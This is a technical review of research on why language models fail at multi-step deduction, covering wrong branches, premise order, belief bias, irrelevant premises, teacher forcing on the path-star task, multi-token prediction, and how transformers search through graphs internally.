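| dumpus | 1 hop | 2 hops (vumpus, then numpus or dull) | 1 |

The result is the same for an ontology of any length, because the branch to the property always ends after one hop. Breadth-first search takes two rounds at each of the first four forks, but at "dumpus", where the model went wrong, it finds the goal in the first round.

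By comparison, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) trains models on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Low lookahead easily arises by accident. When *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* generated random graphs without controlling for lookahead, it was typically 1 or 2.

A simple procedure would solve every question in the 2022 test. If the current concept has the property in the question, the procedure writes it down and stops. Otherwise, it climbs to the next concept. (If the question is about a concept, it climbs until that concept appears.) The procedure is greedy because it never explores alternatives or backtracks, so the test cannot show that greedy reasoning is bound to fail. text-davinci-002 often missed a goal one hop away and had trouble recovering once it had passed it. The questions do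 not test for a different weakness, failing to plan many steps ahead.

The effect of sentence order also suggests that something other than search was involved. Reordering the sentences changes neither the graph nor the lookahead, but the model did much worse on long proofs in the top-down order. One possible reason is that it tended to apply the first matching rule it found. In Alex's and Polly's questions, which use the top-down order, the rule leading to the next concept always comes before the rule about the property, as in "Dumpuses are vumpuses. Every dumpus is not hot." A model with this tendency would miss the goal there, but would reach it in Fae's question, which uses the bottom-up order and puts the property rule first. This is a conjecture, since the experiments did not vary the order of these two rules separately.

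Later papers describe the finding differently. Huang and colleagues write that language models reason greedily at branch points, which is close to the evidence. Rameshkumar and colleagues write that the models collapse on complete proofs once several steps are available. That is too strong, since text-davinci-002 did quite well on three-hop questions, which also contain branch points.

Saparov and He limit their claims to short modus ponens proofs in simple sentences. They go beyond their data only in inferring that chain-of-thought prompting will not be enough for mathematics, because mathematical proofs offer many more possible steps at each stage. They leave open which part of the model's training taught it to reason.

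## Is the wrong branch the real cause of failure?

When text-davinci-002 failed to find a proof in the 2022 experiments, its first error was usually a valid step off the correct path. This wrong branch may have caused the failure, but the model could still have finished the proof after taking it, because a valid detour leaves all earlier conclusions in place. Other possible causes of the failure, or of the wrong branch itself, are the order of the premises, what the model had learned about the world, irrelevant premises, and rules of deduction that were rare in its training data.

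Experiments since 2022 have found that models fail even on problems that have no wrong branches, so something else must cause those failures. The experiments also found that models can take a wrong branch and still reach the goal, which means a wrong branch alone does not make a proof fail.

### The order of the premises

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models puzzles adapted from SimpleLogic, with invented words in the rules ("if feg and tess, then rabe"). The conclusion is true in every puzzle, and the model must prove it. Only a completely valid proof counts. The team presented the rules in the order the proof uses them (forward), in reverse (backward) and in three shuffled orders. They used 200 puzzles for each number of rules.

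In the simplest version, the proof needs every rule in the puzzle. A model can apply any rule whose conditions hold, in any order, and it will eventually reach the goal, because no valid step leads away from it. With only four rules, GPT-4-turbo proved about 99% of the conclusions in every order. With 12 rules, order made a large difference:

| Model | Forward | Shuffled (range of three orders) | Backward |
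|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0–84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 59.5–74.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5–2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.5% |

These puzzles had no wrong branch to take, so a wrong branch cannot explain the failures. GPT-4-turbo's most common error was to invent a fact, which it did in 1.5% of forward puzzles and in 10 to 12.5% of the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use the rules in the order they appear. Suppose that A is true and the rules are "if B, then C" and "if A, then B", in that order. A model that starts with the first rule needs B, which it has not proved yet, and may simply assert it. Sometimes a model instead declared that no proof existed, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in about half of the shuffled puzzles. Giving up early is a failure to search, but it doesn't involve a wrong branch either.

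Other versions of the puzzles include distracting rules, which can lead to valid but useless conclusions. Adding ten such rules reduced GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 96.5% to 57.5% even in the forward order, a much larger loss than shuffling caused without them. Wrong branches may account for part of that loss, but the published breakdown of errors covers only the puzzles without distracting rules, so it does not show how often a useless step came first.

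Sentence order also affects accuracy on ordinary word problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. When the sentence about the lost bills came last, all four models failed, although the sentence still made clear that he lost them on the way home. One model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. Across 220 pairs of original and reordered problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop probably overstates the usual effect of reordering, because the researchers looked for orders that made a model fail.

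### Believable conclusions

In the 2022 test, real names arranged in false hierarchies gave slightly lower accuracy than invented names. Belief can distort a judgment even when no search for a proof is needed. For example, the argument "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid because the readers who are professors may not be students. If "are professors" becomes "write essays", the argument keeps its form and is still invalid, but people accept it more readily because they believe the conclusion. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

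Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new arguments of this kind and gave them to people and language models. The study's later version tested five models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. All five were significantly more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Their main bias was to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Worked examples improved accuracy slightly but did not remove the effect.

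Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. People do better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Three of the five models also did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. On the easiest task, which asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, the researchers found no significant effect of belief on accuracy.

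These experiments compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, without asking it to write a proof. They show that belief can cause errors even when there is no wrong branch to take, but they do not show how much of the bias remains when a model reasons at length before answering.

The order and belief results both come from models that have since been replaced, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still treat such biases as fundamental weaknesses, but they survey earlier studies rather than running new tests. They trace the biases to human errors in the training text, to a network design in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and to training on the preferences of human raters, who are themselves biased.

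### Irrelevant premises

Real problems usually come with more information than the solution needs. For *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025), Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues generated 500 math word problems and added irrelevant facts to them. In the hardest version, they added three groups of these facts, and the facts within each group could be combined to derive more irrelevant conclusions. As a control, they wrote problems of the same length in which every fact was relevant.

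| Model | Original problem | With three irrelevant groups | Same length, all relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 50.1% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

Three of the models did clearly better on the control problems even though those require longer proofs, so the irrelevant facts hurt their performance more than the extra steps did. DeepSeek-R1's one-point difference is within the margin of error. QwQ-32B's low scores are harder to interpret because the experiment limited the context to 4,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a model that writes long reasoning.

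Opedal and colleagues also measured the efficiency of each proof that reached the right answer:

efficiency = |P\*| / |P|

Here |P| is the number of different statements in the model's proof, and |P\*| is the number in the shortest possible proof. If a model writes ten different statements where five would be enough, its efficiency is 50%. Counting statements instead of tokens separates useless deductions from wordiness.

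One problem asks how many parrots Eddie has. The shortest proof uses only the sentences about parrots and takes four deductions. Llama-3.1-8B first worked out that Rahel has 122 keys, Winnah has 53 packets and Imogene has 151 crayons. Then it turned to the parrots and correctly answered 26. All three detours were valid, and none of them did any harm. (They would not even count as misleading steps in the 2022 scheme, because they start from facts outside the shortest proof.)

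DeepSeek-R1 also made unnecessary calculations. Its efficiency was 89.4% when the irrelevant facts concerned other people and other objects, but 67.8% when they mentioned similar names and the same kind of object as the question. Roughly a third of its distinct calculations were unnecessary in the second case. These figures count only arithmetic and come from a cruder parser than the one used for Llama and Qwen, although a manual check found that it classified about 95% of the calculations correctly. DeepSeek-R1 still got 97.6% of the answers right with three irrelevant groups, so it could take many wrong branches and rarely fail.

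The effect of shared words suggests that the models favored steps that resembled the question, as a greedy search does when it scores each option by its resemblance to the goal. If the question is about parrots, a model that works this way will do well when the irrelevant facts are about keys and badly when they are about other people's parrots. In a further analysis, Llama and Qwen made their deductions in an order closer to depth-first search than to breadth-first search, though Opedal and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

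Relevance also seems harder to judge when the proof is incomplete. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tests models on statements in the Web Ontology Language, a formal language for describing how concepts are related. Some problems lack premises that the conclusion needs, and the model has to pick out the relevant premises from those that remain. As more premises were missing, the overlap between the models' choices and the correct set fell by up to 38%. This may be because models judge relevance partly by completing the proof, which they cannot do when premises are missing.

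### Unfamiliar rules of deduction

PrOntoQA uses only modus ponens, so it cannot show whether a model can handle proofs that need other rules. In 2023, Saparov, Pang and colleagues extended it to six rules in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*. They called the new dataset PrOntoQA-OOD, for "out-of-demonstration", because the test proofs can differ from the worked examples in the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), PaLM (540 billion parameters), LLaMA (65 billion) and FLAN-T5 (11 billion), usually with eight worked examples.

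When the examples demonstrated the rule in question, most of the models could use all six. FLAN-T5 managed only modus ponens and splitting a combined statement. The researchers then removed the rule from the examples and left the other five in:

| Rule | Example | Usable without a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Fae is a cat, and every cat is a mammal, so Fae is a mammal | Somewhat |
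| Joining statements | Fae is a cat, and Fae is soft, so Fae is a cat and soft | Yes |
| Splitting a statement | Fae is a cat and soft, so Fae is soft | Yes |
| Adding an alternative | Fae is a cat, so Fae is a cat or a dog | Yes |
| Proof by cases | Fae is a cat or a dog, and either would make Fae a mammal, so Fae is a mammal | No |
| Proof by contradiction | If Fae were a fish, Fae would have gills, but Fae has none, so Fae is not a fish | Only by another route, and only GPT-3.5 |

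Proof by cases and proof by contradiction both require the model to assume something not yet proved. In one failed example, the premises implied that Max was a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and the task was to prove that Max was a gorpus. A correct proof would assume each of the three in turn and derive each time that Max is a gorpus. GPT-3.5 wrote "Max is a tumpus" as if it were a fact, which made the step invalid.

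Saparov and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 managed proofs by contradiction without a demonstration, and shortly afterwards that no model did. The statements can be reconciled because GPT-3.5 used a different rule, modus tollens, which goes directly from "every fish has gills" and "Fae has no gills" to "Fae is not a fish". This let it reach the right conclusion without supposing anything, whereas proof by cases has no such substitute.

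Most of the models overcame this weakness after a few demonstrations, which suggests that it came from not knowing the form of the argument rather than from choosing the wrong branch.

The models did better on new combinations of familiar rules. When each example showed a single rule and the test proof combined several, accuracy in all but three experiments was close to, and sometimes higher than, accuracy with combined examples. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had difficulty with proofs that combined four kinds of rule.

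When the examples were two steps deep, accuracy fell as the test proofs grew to five steps. It also fell when the examples were as deep as the test proofs, so most of the drop came from the difficulty of longer proofs rather than the mismatch in depth. Models could handle wider proofs, in which a single step involves more statements, when they had to split a statement, but only GPT-3.5 could join more statements than the examples did.

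The worked examples could also cause errors. When they contained no distractor sentences, GPT-3.5 sometimes copied distractors from the test question into its proof. Every rule in such an example is used in its proof, so it is reasonable to infer from them that every rule should be copied. A reader who saw only the resulting proof might mistake the copied sentences for the result of a bad search.

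### Good plans, faulty steps

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces a more recent benchmark, ProofGrid, which removes belief from the problem by using only abstract formulas with no real-world content. Its 15 tasks include writing proofs, checking them and filling in their gaps. Most use a formal language simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks the result. The program ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. The study covers 24 models released between late 2024 and spring 2026.

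On the basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On MATH 500, a set of math problems graded only on final answers, the same three models score within four percentage points of each other. In a harder division, o3 wrote 22% of the proofs correctly and o4-mini 6%. The benchmark also includes challenge tasks that no model could solve when the study appeared, though newer models may do better.

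In 2022, the best model wrote mostly valid steps but planned badly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report nearly the opposite, that leading models often have a surprisingly good strategy for the proof but make mistakes in carrying it out. Many of these mistakes are invalid inferences that the same model rejects when given them on their own, so ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation. A wrong branch explains them no better, because a misleading step is valid by definition. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found explanations that contradicted themselves and verdicts that changed partway through an answer.

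Planning may still be a problem for these models. Some of the tasks that remain far from solved require keeping track of many interacting constraints, and finding a plan may be the hard part. ProofGrid also differs from PrOntoQA in its notation, its rules and the size of its proofs, so we cannot attribute the contrast with 2022 to better models alone. Measuring how much planning contributes would require varying the forks while keeping everything else the same.

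### What a greedy choice explains

A greedy choice at a fork explains a failure if the model takes a valid step away from the goal and does not return. In the 2022 proof about Alex, greedy reasoning accounts for the missed goal and the lack of backtracking, but the model also invented a rule at the end of the branch, which was a failure of deduction.

Several of the other failures do not require a choice between branches. A greedy choice does not explain why GPT-4-turbo invented facts in puzzles where every rule was useful, why models accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable, or why GPT-3.5 treated one of three possibilities as a fact. It also does not explain local errors in a proof whose plan is sound, or failures on long chains that never branch.

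At a fork, however, order, belief and shared words are compatible with the greedy explanation, because any of them can make the wrong branch look better. Swapping the two rules at the fork, without changing the graph or the goal, would show whether the choice depended on their order. Replacing the names would show whether it depended on belief.

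## Does training on the next word discourage planning?

Some researchers suspect that the way language models learn is a deeper cause of wrong turns than sentence order, belief or shared words. A model acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next token of existing text, and may never learn to look further ahead. This happens in at least one simple puzzle, though researchers disagree about how far the result applies to other tasks.

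### Teacher forcing

During this training, the model does not continue its own text. Suppose a training text reads "Fae is a cat. Every cat is a mammal. Fae is a mammal." At the last word, the model sees everything before it exactly as it stands in the text, and training makes "mammal" more probable. Perhaps the model would have written "Every cat is a carnivore" as the second sentence. That has no effect on the later predictions, because each of them starts from the correct text again. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For a question p with the correct answer r₁, …, rₙ, training maximizes

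Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here the earlier tokens r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ come from the correct answer, but when the trained model answers a question, the earlier tokens are its own output.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) find two familiar arguments about next-token prediction incomplete. Its defenders point out that the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities, so a good enough predictor could write anything, including a well-planned proof. But training may not find such a predictor. Critics reply that small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But a model with such a low error rate has learned nearly the right thing, and a program that checked its output and backtracked could still recover a good plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher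 forcing can cause a worse failure, in which the model cannot predict the one token that requires a plan.

### The path-star task

Their test is a graph in which several arms leave one start node and only one arm ends at the goal. Here is an example with five arms:

```
        ┌──> 12 ──> 47 ──> 80 ──> 3
        ├──> 66 ──> 21 ──> 94 ──> 58
  35 ───┼──> 71 ──> 9  ──> 40 ──> 17   (goal)
        ├──> 28 ──> 83 ──> 5  ──> 62
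        └──> 90 ──> 14 ──> 77 ──> 31
```

The model receives the 20 arrows as pairs of numbers in random order, followed by the start (35) and the goal (17). It must write the path 35, 71, 9, 40, 17. The numbers change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model cannot memorize the answers.

All the arms are four arrows long, so the first step has a lookahead of min{4, 4} = 4. Working backward is much easier because there are no choices to make. The only arrow into 17 comes from 40, the only arrow into 40 comes from 9, and the only arrow into 9 comes from 71, so three lookups give the first step.

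With teacher forcing, the model can learn an even easier method for most of the path. When it learns to predict 9, its input already includes the correct 71, and only one arrow leaves 71. The same lookup gives 40 and then 17. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

The lookup fails only for 71, because five arrows leave 35. To predict that node, the model has to chain the three backward lookups inside the forward pass. If any link is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward a partly correct chain. With ten candidate operations for each link, there would be 10³ = 1,000 possible chains, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the arm. The model could have learned the separate links from the later nodes, but it already predicts those nodes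 by the shortcut and learns nothing more from them.

A model in this state picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it finds the goal 20% of the time. Its failures look just like greedy reasoning, since every step follows an arrow but the path ends in the wrong place.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 puzzles of each shape: GPT-Mini, a small transformer that started from scratch; GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text; and Mamba, a different type of network. These are the shares of correct paths on new five-arm puzzles:

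| Model | Ordinary training | Path written backward | All nodes predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 19.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0% |

With ordinary training, all three models did no better than guessing, although they fitted their training puzzles perfectly. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node. The models then followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, wherever it led.

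Reversing the target solved the problem. The model writes 17 first, then 40, 9, 71 and 35, finding each node with a single lookup. In effect, it writes out its reasoning backward from the goal before it commits to a first step.

The last column shows results from training with a dummy token in place of the correct earlier nodes. This removed the shortcut, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it worked backward. GPT-Mini and Mamba could not fit even the training puzzles, so they scored below chance.

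The shortcut is harmful because it uses up the training signal, but removing the later nodes does not help. GPT-2 Large scored 18.9% when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to predict only the first node. They expect similar failures wherever an early choice depends on something that comes later, such as when a novelist must plan a twist before writing the scenes that set it up. They did not test stories or very large models.

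### How much of the failure comes from the puzzle

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then changed the puzzle. When the arrows of each arm stayed together in order and the question came before the graph, a small model learned the task in every run, with two to five arms. This version is much easier because the first node of an arm is always the same distance from its last node in the list. For the shuffled version, Frydenlund proved that a standard transformer can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

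Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several ways to make small shuffled puzzles learnable, most of them with ordinary teacher forcing. One is to have the question name a node partway along the arm. If the question names 9, the model needs one backward lookup to find 71. If it names 40, the model needs two, and for 17 it needs three, so it can learn the chain link by link. Training on arms of different lengths, training on certain branching trees, and hiding some of the correct earlier nodes also worked. Several of these versions leave the shortcut in place, so the shortcut cannot fully explain why the original puzzle is hard. In Frydenlund's view, it is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself to learn from.

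Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list the arms by matching each arm's first node with its last. This requires only following arrows, not choosing between arms, yet the model solved the task in 4 of 80 runs. None of the successful changes worked on larger graphs, however, and naming a node partway along succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under settings close to the original ones.

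Even without such help, models can learn to solve puzzles with short arms. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained each model on puzzles of a single depth, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had done, but included shorter arms. A small transformer learned to choose the right arm when the arms had three nodes after the start, but failed at four. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested no arms shorter than four, so the two results agree. After further training on the puzzles, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o succeeded at five.

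Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on shorter puzzles could do better than chance on arms of up to eight nodes, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight nodes never did. The networks could evidently carry out at least part of the longer search, but they did not learn it from the long puzzles alone. Even small transformers learn to look much further ahead when training mixes easy and hard searches on carefully balanced graphs, as in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*.

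Much of the failure therefore comes from the puzzle's design. It combines arms of equal length, meaningless labels, shuffled arrows and training at a single depth, and ordinary text rarely has all of these at once. The failure still supports a narrower point about teacher forcing, that a hard early choice is difficult to learn when everything after it is easy to predict from that choice. Finished proofs may well have this property, since a reader who has seen the right first step can often guess the next few.

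The argument does little to explain the 2022 failures, because the forks in those questions had a lookahead of only 1. A transformer would easily solve a path-star puzzle with so little lookahead.

### Predicting several tokens

Multi-token prediction is a milder remedy than hiding all the earlier nodes. The model still receives the correct earlier tokens in training, but extra outputs must predict tokens beyond the next one. At 35, for example, it must predict both 71 and the 9 that follows without being given 71, so a single lookup is no longer enough. The finished model can still write one token at a time. DeepSeek used a form of this method to train DeepSeek-V3.

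In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared multi-token prediction with ordinary training on puzzles with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many examples the model saw. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples. Multi-token prediction also helped in most tests on trees that branch at every step. The shortcut does not exist in those trees, so the method must do more than block it.

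Huang and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer on a tiny graph to find out what else the extra output does. It gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then finds the node that points to the goal. With ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, and the model doesn't learn this backward method.

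The benefit of training a model to predict several tokens at a time varies widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model learned to predict seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tested multi-token prediction under the original path-star conditions, with 200,000 fixed examples, and found that it did not solve all of the graphs. Their method, which trains the network to predict its next internal state as well as the next token, came close to 100% accuracy on all three graph shapes they tried.

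In the Countdown experiments, most of the arithmetic errors came in the last equation. A model that had combined the numbers badly at the start would be left with no correct way to reach the target, so it would write a false equation that produced it. Text-davinci-002 did something very similar when it invented rules after taking a step that was valid but did not lead to the proof.

Training methods that improve results on puzzles have not yet shown a clear advantage in general language models. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text, the average score on standard benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token prediction and 58.7% with multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction also made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. Predicting the internal state gave 59.2% at best. These benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that require little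 planning, and the models are small, so a benefit for long proofs is still possible.

### False first steps

A model may also have learned to plan and still plan badly at the start of an answer. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines prior expectations with new evidence:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

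Here s is a possible continuation of the text and I is the prompt. P(s) is the model's prior, its general expectation of what such texts look like, and P(I | s) measures how well s fits the prompt. Yan and colleagues suggest that prompts written by people differ subtly from the model's own text, so the model is less certain which continuation fits them. At first the prior dominates and pulls the answer toward something typical. As the model writes more, its uncertainty falls and the plan moves toward a continuation that fits the prompt.

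Yan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, each model wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, starting from 69 different first values. The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from the network's internal state. Their predictions quickly got worse for guesses further ahead. But when they always predicted the third guess ahead, the predictions improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign that the plan settles down. A simpler explanation may be that the models used greedy decoding, which can lead to repetitive text, and the third number ahead in a repeating list is predictable even without a plan.

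In the other experiment, the models received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list. Each model then continued a list containing only the 64 numbers it had generated. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. But with a mean of −30, its first number was further off after its own sample than after the real one. For Qwen, none of the seven direct comparisons showed a significant difference. The evidence for the theory is mixed even for lists of numbers.

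Proofs fit the theory less well. A list can recover from a bad first number because the later numbers do not depend on it, but a proof that takes a wrong branch has to go back to the point where it branched. Unlike a proof with a false first step, the 2022 proof about Alex went wrong only at its last hop.

### Planning inside large models

Training on the next token does not prevent all planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found that before the model began the second line, it had internal activity representing possible last words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

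Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that reading future words from a network's internal state shows only what the model is going to write, which may be a bad plan. The interventions showed more, because changing the planned word changed the words that led up to it, so the plan affected the line. But a poet can choose any of several endings, and many lines will lead to each one. In a proof, the question fixes the ending and most sequences of steps don't reach it, so a model can hold the goal in its internal state and still be unable to find the first step toward it.

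The path-star puzzle tests for that first step. Xu and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.4 with its written reasoning turned off and a few solved examples in the prompt. The model chose the right arm more often than chance on puzzles up to seven steps deep. Because the arms look alike from the start, it must have used information from the goal before it wrote anything. The criterion was lenient, since a model passed at a given depth if it beat chance for at least one number of arms. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the backward search before answering, and these solved puzzles 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates.

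## How far ahead can a transformer search before it writes a step?

A model that doesn't explore branches in its text has to choose a branch at each fork within the forward pass that produces the next step. In a transformer, that pass runs through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. In each layer, attention copies information between tokens, which lets the model combine "Fae is a cat" with "every cat is a mammal". If a layer could follow only one arrow of the graph, a network with six layers could look at most six steps ahead. It would have to guess at any fork whose lookahead (the number of search rounds needed to determine the next step) is greater than six.

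Reasoning models can explore in writing, but looking ahead still saves them work because they don't write out the dead ends they avoid. The limit on looking ahead also matters to people who supervise models by reading their reasoning. As Xu and colleagues point out, a model that cannot plan far internally may have to write its plans down.

### Three kinds of training graph

For *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on search alone. Each problem lists the arrows of a graph in random order, followed by a start node and a goal. The network must output the next node on a path to the goal. The main networks had six layers and handled graphs of up to 41 nodes. A program generated 883 million new problems over the course of training, so a lack of data is very unlikely to explain a failure.

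The team used three kinds of graph, trained one network on each, and tested every network on all three:

- For a naïve graph, the program lines up the nodes and draws random arrows from left to right. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer.
- A star graph has the shape of a path-star puzzle, but the number and length of the arms vary from problem to problem.
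- For a balanced graph, the program first picks a lookahead, with every value from 1 to 20 equally likely. It then builds a graph with that lookahead in which surface clues do not help to find the answer.

Twenty is the maximum for this size, because a start node and two branches of 20 nodes already make 41.

The network trained on naïve graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that appeared in its training data. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. Only the network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

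A network can solve most problems on naïve graphs by checking whether the goal is one or two arrows away, so it gains little by learning to search further. That check usually fails on balanced graphs. Balanced graphs also vary in depth, so the training data includes easy versions of the hard problems, which the original path-star puzzle lacked. Even so, a network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 could solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

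The results do not seem to depend on the abstract format. When Saparov and colleagues wrote each arrow as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", new networks learned in much the same way.

### Path merging

A network with six layers solved problems with a lookahead of 20, so it must have done more than follow one arrow per layer. Saparov and colleagues found that it used a method they call path merging. For each node, the network stores a list of the nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a node at the far end of that list and adds that node's own list to it.

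The method is easiest to follow on a small graph. Here the start is A and the goal is F, so the first step has a lookahead of 5:

```
        ┌──> B ──> C ──> D ──> E ──> F   (goal)
  A ────┤
        └──> V ──> W ──> X ──> Y ──> Z
```

The table shows the lists for four of the nodes.

| | From B | From D | From V | From X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | C | E | W | Y |
| After layer 2 | C, D | E, F | W, X | Y, Z |
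| After layer 3 | C, D, E, F | E, F | W, X, Y, Z | Y, Z |

The first layer only reads the arrows, so B's list contains C. The second layer copies D from C's list to B's and extends D's list to E and F, so the third layer can add both to B's list at once. B's list now contains the goal and V's does not, so the right answer is B. The same method works backward, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it.

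The reach can double with every layer because each merge can join two stretches of path that are each as long as the longest found so far. After n layers, a list can extend 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps, which is 32 steps for six layers. The network does this for all nodes at once, including those that turn out to be irrelevant.

This is the opposite of greedy reasoning, since the network follows both branches to the end before it writes anything.

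To detect path merging, Saparov and colleagues gave a trained network a problem and changed its attention weights one at a time. If a change made the network's original answer clearly less likely, they marked the corresponding copying operation as important. They then replaced single nodes in the input with unused ones to see what information each important operation depended on, and linked the operations they could explain into a chain from the first layer to the last. They counted a problem as explained by path merging only if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path through to the answer.

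The team applied this analysis to 2,000 problems and found path merging in almost all of them for the trained networks. They did not find this in a network with random weights, so the analysis does not detect merges everywhere. The trained networks may have used other methods alongside path merging on some problems.

The networks often merged shorter lists than they could have. They had more layers than they needed, so training did not require them to double their reach with every merge. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads not far above 12.

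### When training rewards a shortcut

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why the choice of training graphs matters so much. In its related but simpler task, connections run both ways, and the network has to determine for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them.

They first trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks got almost every new random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

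The chains were short enough for two layers. For a simplified transformer with n layers, Ye and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3ⁿ steps apart, and that no nonnegative weights work for every graph with distances of 3ⁿ + 1. The reach triples here because a node can find any other node whose list overlaps its own and then copy that node's list. If each list reaches d steps, the other node may be 2d steps away, and its list reaches d steps further. With two layers, the limit is 9 steps, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain.

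The networks had instead learned to treat two nodes as connected if both had many connections. This often works on random graphs but fails on separate chains. Ye and colleagues show how training can favor such a shortcut. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the network's layers, merging cannot join them, but the shortcut can still give the right answer, so training strengthens it. When all connected nodes are within reach, the shortcut mostly adds errors on graphs with separate parts, so training suppresses it.

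This suggests leaving graphs that are too deep out of the training data. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with distances of up to 9 did generalize to the separate chains. But the cutoff can be too low. In a test, a one-layer network, whose limit is 3 steps, did not generalize to distances of 3 after training on distances of up to 2.

The proofs about training assume a simplified network with nonnegative weights, and judging whether two nodes are connected differs from choosing the next step. But the experiments show that a network can fail to search even when it has enough layers.

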